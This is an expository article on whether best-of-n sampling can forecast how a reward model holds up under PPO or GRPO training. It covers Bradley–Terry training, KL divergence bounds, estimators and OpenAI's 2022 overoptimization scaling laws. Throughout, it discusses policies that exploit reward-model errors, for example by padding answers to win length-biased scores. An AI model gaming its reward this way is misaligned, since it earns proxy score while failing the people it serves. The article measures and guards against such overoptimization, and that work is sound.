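# Can best-of-n sampling predict how a reward model holds up under reinforcement learning?

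## Reward models and the case for a cheap test

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the answer. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in training chatbots and similar systems. A language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Having people judge every answer would be too expensive, so the reward model is used instead. Its scores are imperfect estimates of human judgment, and training hard against them tends to expose their errors.

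A developer choosing among several reward models wants to know which will hold up under reinforcement learning. The direct test is to train a language model against each one and examine the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold-standard approach but also "prohibitively expensive". Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, object that when a trained model turns out badly, the result does not show whether the reward model or the training process was at fault. Best-of-n sampling takes less compute. The language model, before any such training, writes n answers to a prompt, and the tester keeps the one the reward model scores highest and checks how good it is. It is an open question how well this check predicts what reinforcement learning would do with the same reward model.

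### Learning from comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, so reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

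The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small added part that outputs one number instead of the next word. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions. A score of 3 from one reward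 model therefore need not mean the same thing as a 3 from another.

In the South African pair, the preferred answer is both more up to date and many times longer. The comparison gives the network no information about which difference led to the preference. Users tend to favour long answers, and reward models can learn to do the same, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, including at lengths where longer is no longer better. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

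The reward model is the *proxy*, which training maximizes. The *gold reward* is the experiment's standard of true quality. It seldom comes from a panel of people, because enough reliable human labels would cost too much. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller proxies on its labels. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems, where correctness can serve as the gold reward. Both are imperfect measures, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reasonably asks researchers to state what their independent measure measures.

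*Overoptimization* occurs when training optimizes the proxy so far that the gold reward levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a typical pattern in which the proxy score almost always improves, but true quality improves only for an initial period. If the reward model favours length, for example, early training makes answers better by expanding a bare name into a full sentence with a date. Later, the model answers the same question with a page on the history of the presidency, which the proxy scores even higher although readers don't want it.

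### How PPO and GRPO use the scores

In reinforcement learning the language model that writes the answers is the *policy*, and the same model before any optimization against the reward model is the *base policy*. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works in rounds. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A further network, the value function, estimates what score to expect at each point in the text. The amount by which the outcome beats or misses that estimate is the advantage $A$. The algorithm raises the probability of word pieces (tokens) with a positive advantage and lowers the others, by maximizing

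$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the push on a well-rewarded token ends once it has become 1.2 times as probable. That is the "proximal" part. The limit holds for one round only, though, and the next round begins from wherever the last one ended, so many small steps can add up to a long journey.

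Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the limited steps and drops the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this saves the memory a value function would need. But GRPO usually draws many more answers per prompt, because it measures each answer against the others in its group.

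Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and the common measure of how far is the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

with $\pi$ for the optimized policy and $\pi_0$ for the base policy. For answers that the new policy writes, it averages the logarithm of how many times more probable they have become. If every one of them is 20 times as probable as before, the divergence is about 3 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A *KL penalty* subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward, or adds it to the loss. The policy then has to earn enough extra score to pay for each departure from the base policy. Liu and colleagues give the reason for it: without such a restraint the policy may drift far away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. A page-long reply to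 a one-line question would be expensive under the penalty, because the base policy would hardly ever write one.

Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as the field has moved towards training on tasks with checkable answers, and that many such programs switch it off. Wen and colleagues also set it to zero in their PPO experiments. A result "under PPO" can therefore come from a policy trained with or without the penalty.

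### Two cheaper tests

The test of a reward model that takes the least compute involves no optimization. It measures how often the reward model ranks answers correctly in a fixed set of pairs with known preferences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) calls this proportion *accuracy* and notes that most current benchmarks focus on it. Accuracy predicts the quality of the optimized policy less well than one would hope. Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlations between three benchmarks and results after PPO ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best language models came from reward models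 of moderate accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a fixed benchmark of its own, but warns that picking the top scorer on it does not ensure a good model after RLHF.

Part of the problem is the pairs themselves. In a mathematics benchmark that Kim and colleagues examined, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. The human solutions averaged about 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written solutions, and the wrong answers tended to be wordy. A reward model could do well on such pairs by scoring shorter solutions higher, without checking any mathematics. Better pairs help a good deal, but optimization favors the answers that the reward model scores highest, and a fixed set of ordinary answers may contain few of those.

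Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base policy. Raising n puts more pressure on the proxy, though the increases get smaller, and n alone sets an upper limit on the KL divergence. Suppose the base policy answers the question about the president in anything from 2 to 300 words. A reward model that favours length will choose a longish answer out of 4 and probably one near 300 words out of 1,000. If the gold score of the chosen answers falls as n rises, the test has exposed the fault without any training of the language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* shows many reward models overoptimizing in this way on a coding benchmark.

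A best-of-n test can still take a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each of about 500 problems. They count more than 500,000 inferences for a single reward model, which they consider too many for a routine benchmark. Anyone comparing several reward models on one base policy can reuse the same answers and repeat only the scoring.

### What the test might predict

The forecasting claim compares two reward models, A and B, using the same base policy, prompts and gold reward. It holds that if A's best-of-n winners have lower gold quality than B's at a given n, then reinforcement learning against A, with PPO or GRPO, will give a worse result than the same training against B. "Worse" can mean at least three things here.

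How a reward model "holds up" may refer to the trained policy's final gold score, which is what a developer who wants a good product cares about. It may also refer to the *proxy–gold divergence*, the gap, on a common scale, between the proxy and gold scores of the answers that optimization selects. This gap is relevant to *exploitability under reinforcement learning*, the extent to which a policy trained against the reward model gains proxy score without gaining gold reward, or while losing it. Or the claim may be only that the test would rank several reward models in the same order as training would, whatever the actual scores.

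A reward model can be exploited more than another and still produce the better policy. Suppose the base policy scores 0 on both the proxy and gold scales. Training against reward model A ends with a proxy score of 3.0 and a gold score of 1.5, while training against B ends with 1.0 and 0.9. A produces the better policy, but its gap between proxy and gold scores is 1.5, compared with 0.1 for B. A test that predicted both gaps perfectly would therefore mislead a developer who took a small gap to mean a good policy.

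Another weakness of the gap is that it can be large even when selecting by the proxy does no harm. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The gap then equals the constant, but the proxy still ranks every answer correctly. Wahi recommends reporting the proxy and gold scores separately and, where it helps, the change in the gap since the base policy.

Published work often discusses overoptimization but measures the final gold score. Kim and colleagues compute a "degree of overoptimization" from the gap between proxy and gold curves under best-of-n, then correlate it with the number of problems the PPO-trained policy solves. The correlation is strong, and larger gaps under best-of-n are associated with weaker policies after PPO. But the number of solved problems doesn't show whether the same reward models also have a large gap *during* PPO.

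### Why the forecast might hold, and where it can break

The argument for the test is short enough to set out in premises:

1. Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO all favour answers for their proxy score, and none of them has access to the gold reward.
2. The reward model is the same fixed function in each case, so an answer that it overrates under one method it overrates under the others.
3. The overrated answers that reinforcement learning would make common already turn up, in recognizable form, among n draws from the base policy.

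If all of these hold, the errors that spoil the best-of-n winners are the errors that will spoil the trained policy.

The first premise is true almost by construction, apart from the KL penalty. So is the second, as long as nobody retrains the reward model during training. Wahi makes the same point with the example of length. If a scorer rewards length and hardly checks correctness, that same fault can make a model wordier in training and can lead selection to keep the wordier candidates.

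The third premise can fail because best-of-n, as Gao and colleagues put it, searches very locally around the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy left by the previous step. In the earlier example, the base policy's answers run to 300 words at most. If the reward model's scores go wrong at 150 words, best-of-n will reveal the error quickly. But if the scores are sensible up to 800 words and only then begin to favor padding, the best of 1,000 draws will look fine. PPO can first make 300-word answers normal, after which 400-word answers begin to appear in its batches, and so on until it produces padding that the base policy would practically never have written.

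However, a method that can move further from its starting point won't necessarily end badly. Wahi points out that a method may move far in directions where the reward model stays accurate, and that a small change can be enough to exploit an error close to the starting point. The outcome depends on where a particular reward model's errors lie relative to the answers each method can reach. The premises above don't establish this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

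## How to measure proxy–gold divergence with best-of-n

The test produces two curves for each reward model, which plot the average proxy score and average gold score of the best-of-n winner against n.

1. Choose a set of prompts, ideally similar to those that reinforcement learning will use and absent from the reward model's own training data.
2. Draw N answers to each prompt from the base policy, where N is at least the largest n of interest.
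3. Score every answer with the proxy and with the gold reward.
4. Put the two sets of scores on a common scale.
5. For each n up to N, estimate the average proxy score and the average gold score of the answer that the proxy would pick from n draws, and plot both. The vertical distance between the curves is the proxy–gold divergence at that n.

Published versions differ mostly in size. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 prompts with 256 answers each. The gold reward for each answer was the average of ten GPT-4 grades. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each and took the gold scores from another reward model.

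Step 4 needs some care because the gap between the proxy and gold curves depends on how the scores are scaled. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) normalizes proxy scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, using a separate set of answers to estimate both. If the tester treats the gold scores the same way, both curves start near 0 at n = 1, and their height measures standard deviations above an average answer. Scaling the proxy scores doesn't change the gold curve, since the winner depends only on their order. But doubling every proxy score makes the proxy curve climb twice as fast, so the gaps of two reward models are comparable only if the tester scaled both models' scores in the same way.

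Putting both scores on a common scale removes a constant offset like the one in Wahi's example, but some gap will still appear. If proxy and gold scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.7, the best of 100 answers averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy scale and 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 on the gold scale. The gap has grown from 0 to 0.75, even though the gold score rose steadily as n increased. Further selection does harm only when the gold curve falls, so both curves are worth keeping even where a single number, such as Kim and colleagues' score γ, summarizes them.

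### Every n from one pool

The simplest way to estimate a point on the curve is to draw n answers, record the gold score of the one with the highest proxy score, and repeat. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a web-browsing question-answering model, points out that this is wasteful because each estimate requires n new answers, which aren't reused for other values of n. Its appendix gives a better estimator, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and much later work adopted.

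Sort the N answers to a prompt by proxy score, lowest first, and let $g_i$ be the gold score of the i-th. Any n answers picked at random from the pool are as fair a sample of n draws as n fresh ones. So one can average the winner's gold score over all $\binom{N}{n}$ possible subsets of size n. Nobody has to list the subsets. The i-th answer wins exactly when it is in the subset and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ subsets. The estimate is therefore

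$$\hat V(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i .$$

The estimator is unbiased for every n up to N, so its average over many pools approaches the true value. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses the same formula for both curves, replacing the $g_i$ with proxy scores to get the proxy curve.

An example with four answers shows how the method works. Their gold scores, listed from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The proxy scores below are already on the same scale as the gold scores.

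| Answer | Proxy | Gold | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4th | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Gold estimate** | | | 0.425 | 0.433 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| **Proxy estimate** | | | 0.425 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.700 |

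For n = 2, the gold estimate is 0.5/6 + 2(0.9)/6 + 3(0.1)/6 = 0.433. The gold curve rises slightly and then falls sharply, because the answer with the highest proxy score is the worst of the four. As n goes from 1 to 4, the gap between the curves is 0, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60. In a real test, each curve averages these estimates over all the prompts.

When answers tie on proxy score, each gets the average gold score of the tied group, which has the same effect on average as breaking ties at random. Ties are common. Across the 65 combinations of task and reward model in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the median share of prompts with at least one tie was 73%.

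The estimator can be no more accurate than its gold scores. The *WebGPT* team used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to approximate human judgement. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the team expected them to be too high at large enough n, because selection would eventually overoptimize the second model as well.

### How far selection moves the policy

To compare best-of-n with PPO one also needs to know how much optimization a given n amounts to. Let F be an answer's proxy quantile, the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. An answer at F wins if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, which has probability $F^{n-1}$, and it could have been any one of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by

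$$\frac{\pi_n(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = n F^{\,n-1}.$$

With n = 64, the top answer becomes 64 times as probable as under the base policy, while an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about one-twelfth as probable. Only about the top 6% of answers become more probable. No answer can become more than n times as probable, which limits what we can learn from the test about rare answers.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers. Quantiles of the base policy's answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so those of the winners have density $n u^{n-1}$, and

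$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals −1/n. This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,024. The growth is logarithmic, so large distances are out of reach. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI researchers report that reinforcement learning typically got to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to go as far.

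For years papers quoted the formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good answer every time, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. It overestimates because its derivation assigns every draw a distinct rank, even when two draws are the same answer. Choosing one copy over the other then counts as divergence.

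Ties have a similar effect. For example, a reward model might give whole-number scores from 1 to 5, with a fifth of the base policy's answers scoring 5. Once nearly every winning answer scores 5, drawing more samples changes almost nothing, and the divergence from the base policy levels off at log 5, about 1.6 nats. Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two answers have the same score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit Mroueh (2024) with similar bounds that don't need this assumption.

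The size of the error depends on how likely the policy is to repeat an answer. If no single answer has a probability above δ, and scores do not tie, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For paragraph-length answers, δ is usually tiny. If it is one in a billion, the error for n = 256 is below 0.0002 nats. The formula is useless for yes-or-no questions, or for a policy that nearly always gives the same one-line reply. Plotting results against n avoids the problem, but a plot that compares best-of-n with PPO on a KL axis will place the best-of-n points too far to the right where answers repeat.

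### What makes the gold curve turn down

Some gold curves rise and then fall as n increases. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. With the same reward model, accuracy on a harder reasoning benchmark fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. With other reward models, no such decline has appeared at any n tested.

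The density $n u^{n-1}$ is the key to the difference. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of answers at proxy quantile u. Gui and colleagues call this the calibration curve. For a good reward model it slopes upward throughout. The gold curve is a weighted average of it:

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du .$$

With the proxy's own quantile function in place of Q, the integral gives the proxy curve. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives this case in full. As n grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. A fault confined to the top 1% of answers can therefore determine the result, even though it would barely change an accuracy score averaged over all answers.

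One more draw changes the average gold score by

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that all n earlier answers lie below quantile u and the new one lies above it, which moves the winner from below u to above it. This factor peaks at u = n/(n + 1). Whether going from 9 draws to 10 raises or lowers V therefore depends mainly on the slope of Q around the 90th percentile, and going from 99 to 100 depends mainly on the slope around the 99th. If Q never falls, neither does V. If Q rises to a single peak and then declines, V does the same, although its peak may come as early as n = 1, in which case the plot shows only the decline.

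Khalaf and colleagues sort gold curves into four shapes by the slope of Q at its two ends:

| Slope at the lowest proxy scores | Slope at the highest proxy scores | Gold curve as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | keeps improving |
| up | down | rises, then falls |
| down | up | falls, then rises |
| down | down | falls from the start |

They illustrate the second row with 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy agrees with the gold reward except among the proxy's own top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relation between the two. Reversing it for the top 5% was enough to make the gold curve turn down.

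Contrary to their theorem, the gold curve can turn more than once even when the gold reward is bounded. Suppose the gold reward is 0 for the lower half of answers, 1 from there up to the 99th percentile, 0 again up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The gold curve rises to about 0.93 at n = 6, falls to about 0.05 near n = 470, and rises again to above 0.6 by n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that, in general, V has no more turns than Q. The four shapes are a reliable guide when Q turns at most once.

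Whether Q bends down at the top depends on the errors in the proxy score. Gui and colleagues treat the proxy score as the true reward plus an independent error, so a very high score can come from a very good answer or a very large error in its favour. With bell-curve errors, the probability shrinks by a larger factor with each further unit of error, so the highest scores belong to the best answers and the gold curve keeps rising. With Laplace errors, that factor is constant and the curve flattens out. With heavy-tailed errors, a huge error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score carries hardly any information about quality, and best-of-n drifts back to the quality of a single random answer. It can end up even lower, even with bell-curve errors, if the errors are largest for bad answers, because the extreme scores then go mostly to those answers.

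Simulations supported this. The team ran 162 combinations of reward distribution, error type and proxy–gold correlation, each with 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates. In the main set of 54 combinations, the gold curve fell at all six correlations for the four heaviest-tailed errors. A higher correlation made the fall later and smaller but didn't prevent it. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 on a scale about 3.5 wide. In a separate test with errors that grew as quality decreased, the gold curve fell even for one reward model that ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

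Trained reward models did better than these simulations might suggest. Gui and colleagues took answers that Frick, Li and colleagues had released, 32 per prompt from four base policies on five tasks, and scored them with 13 reward models, giving the 65 combinations of reward model and task mentioned earlier. For each combination they computed a *tail excess*, which is the share of correct answers among the proxy's top four minus the share among all 32. It was negative in six combinations, all of them on short Python programming tasks. With one of those reward models, Eurus-7B, correctness rose slightly to a peak at n = 2, then fell 6 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, correctness fell from the first extra draw, with losses of 8 to 17 points. The highest-scoring incorrect programs were longer, more often valid Python, and more often documented than other incorrect programs.

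The tail excess predicted well where a cap on n would help, with an area under the curve of 0.983 on held-out data (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). Plain pairwise accuracy on the same answers did about as well, at 0.972, and the difference was within the noise. The reward models with bad tails in these data were mostly just bad at ranking, although in principle two reward models can have equal accuracy and quite different tails.

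In all six failing combinations, the tail excess changed sign between base policies. For Eurus-7B on the programming tasks, it was +0.13 for answers written by a Llama model and −0.13 for answers written by Claude 3 Haiku. A best-of-n curve therefore describes a reward model together with a particular policy's answers, which matters for forecasting because reinforcement learning changes the policy.

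### Noise at large n

Gui and colleagues also generated larger pools, with 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. Of the 16 resulting gold curves, 13 peaked before n = 256, but only one of them then fell by more than chance could explain. That curve, from a reward model scoring competition answers without the question, peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. The missing question may not have caused the fall. When the team hid the question but kept the usual chat format, the fall shrank to under 1 point and was no longer distinguishable from noise.

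The estimator's weights would lead us to expect such false peaks. The top answer in a pool of N has weight n/N. At n = N it is the only answer that counts, and at n = N/2 it has half the weight, the next one about a quarter and the one after that about an eighth. So the point for n = 128 from a pool of 256 depends mostly on three or four answers per prompt. With correctness as the gold reward and 100 prompts, the standard error at n = N can reach 5 percentage points, and with 500 prompts it can still exceed 2. Neighbouring points also share their top answers, so a few lucky or unlucky ones shift the whole right-hand end of the curve together, which looks like a smooth trend.

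Chen and colleagues consider this reason enough to abandon the curve. When they plotted the gold score of the *second*-best of n, it looked quite different from the best-of-n plot. This is not conclusive, since a real fault in the top few answers would also separate the two curves. They propose averaging the gold score over a larger top slice, say the top quarter by proxy score, and dividing by the prompt's average, so that a random pick scores 1 on average. This measure is much steadier but a milder test. Keeping the top quarter moves the policy by log 4, or 1.4 nats, about as far as best-of-10. For three of their ten reward models, gold scores began to fall only in thinner slices, where the measure also becomes noisy. They left for later work how the measure relates to results after reinforcement learning.

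It helps to use more prompts and a pool several times larger than the largest n of interest. A test for a fall in the gold curve should also account for choosing the peak after seeing the data, as Gui and colleagues did with intervals that cover all the candidate peaks at once. Neither precaution provides information beyond what is in the pool. If a reward model errs only on the highest-scoring 0.01% of responses, those errors change the gold curve at n = 256 by at most 2.5% of the reward's range. For one simulated error type that was only slightly heavy-tailed, the curve was still rising at n = 512, although theory guarantees that it eventually falls.

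### What the test costs

Generating the answers and getting gold scores for them usually account for most of the expense, but the tester does both only once, however many reward models are tested. Grading Chen and colleagues' pool of 25,600 answers with GPT-4 cost $199, and they estimated that a cheaper grader would cost $10. Grading costs almost nothing when the gold reward is a check against a known solution. Each additional reward model only has to score the finished answers, which takes one pass through the network per answer and is much faster than generating them token by token.

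Answers generated under PPO for one reward model can't be used to judge another, because they come from a policy that the first reward model has already changed. Ten reward models therefore need ten training runs, each with its own gold scoring at the end. Chen and colleagues add that the settings need tuning, and warn that a single run may not represent how the same reward model behaves with a different policy. The shared pool also makes comparisons between reward models less noisy than their separate curves, because they all choose from the same answers and an unusually easy or hard batch affects all of them. A developer who switches to another base policy, though, has to generate and grade a new pool.

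## OpenAI's 2022 experiment: different curves for best-of-n and PPO

The comparison between best-of-n and PPO goes back to Gao and colleagues, who optimized against the same reward models with both methods and tracked the gold score throughout. They fitted a formula to each method's gold-score curve. The two formulas have different forms, and the paper gives no way to calculate one from the other.

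### One gold model, many proxies

The team used GPT-3 models and the prompts used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The base policy had 1.2 billion parameters and was already trained on human demonstrations, while the gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. For 100,000 pairs of the policy's own answers, the team labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. These labels had none of the random disagreement found among human annotators. The team then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and dropped two smaller ones that barely beat chance.

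The team ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in one set of runs meant to study the penalty. To put the scores on a common scale, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. They also rescaled each proxy's scores so that the preference probabilities implied by their differences matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

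The paper gives an example of best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy, using the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the top-scoring answer is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it is a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scores at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. At n = 30,000, it is a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Curves for single prompts are this erratic, so the formulas describe averages over many prompts.

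### The two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and R the average gain in gold score. The fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Each reward model has its own α and β for each method. In both formulas, a larger α means a bigger gain, and a larger β means the loss from overoptimization grows faster. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. The PPO curve bends more gently because log d grows much more slowly than d.

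To find each peak, set the slope to zero. For best-of-n,

$$R'(d) = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For PPO,

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*,$$

because at that point α − β log d equals β. (One figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

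PPO's peak is hard to locate in advance because its KL depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20. The same change under best-of-n raises the KL at the peak by only 56%. A developer with a fairly good estimate of β for PPO could therefore still be badly wrong about when to stop training.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They did not test the PPO formula on unseen data in this way. Although they checked that a fit to the early part of each PPO curve extended to the later part, they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula.

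They also say that the PPO formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but makes the formula extrapolate much worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βdᶜ), and the best fits had small values of c. With c = 1 this is the best-of-n formula, and as c approaches 0, with α and β adjusted to match, it becomes the PPO formula. The penalty subtracted from α therefore grows in proportion to d under best-of-n and hardly faster than log d under PPO.

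The data may not separate the two shapes firmly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted PPO's logarithmic formula to policies trained by DPO and two related methods, which learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n shape, fit about as well as the logarithmic formula. These methods are not PPO, so the result doesn't overturn the 2022 fits, but it does suggest that a good fit to the logarithmic formula doesn't distinguish training from best-of-n sampling.

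### The ranking can change with n

The best-of-n formula has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to rank reward models. Take two with invented coefficients: A has α = 1 and β = 0.3, and B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15. A's scores are more useful at first, but they go wrong sooner. Converting n to KL with the usual formula gives these gold gains:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain, A | Gold gain, B |
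|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.66 | 1.06 |

The curves cross where 1 − 0.3d = 0.8 − 0.15d, at d = 1.33, which is about n = 15. A peaks at 0.83 near n = 43, while B keeps improving until about n = 3,300. Even with accurate measurements, a tester would choose A at n = 4 but B, by a wide margin, at n = 1,024.

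Which reward model does better under best-of-n can therefore depend on n, so a forecast for PPO needs the n that corresponds to the planned training run. The obvious way to find that n would be to match the KL divergences of best-of-n and PPO.

### Why KL does not match the two methods

The gold score under best-of-n at a given KL divergence doesn't predict the gold score under PPO at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. At a divergence where the score has already peaked under best-of-n, it may still be rising under PPO.

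KL also grows more slowly with n in best-of-n sampling than with training steps in PPO. Doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats, while KL under PPO without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

More importantly, KL can increase through changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose the base policy opens its answers with one of 20 equally likely phrases, and the choice doesn't affect either reward model's score. If training happens to make the policy use the same phrase every time, KL rises by log 20, or 3.0 nats, which is nearly the total KL of best-of-64. Best-of-n doesn't add KL this way, because the factor by which it changes an answer's probability depends only on the answer's proxy score. The paper also notes the opposite case, in which a tiny but well-aimed change to a policy alters its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

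In the comments on a forum post about the paper, the first author, writing as leogao, explained that they used KL because earlier work had used it to measure optimization by reinforcement learning. KL does give clean trends within one method.

Even within PPO, KL distance can mislead about the proxy–gold gap. In the runs with a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL than it did without one, but the same gold score. The penalty therefore widened the gap and improved quality no more than stopping early would have. More generally, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes KL penalties, reward clipping and early stopping as limits on the total gain that don't distinguish real improvement from reward hacking.

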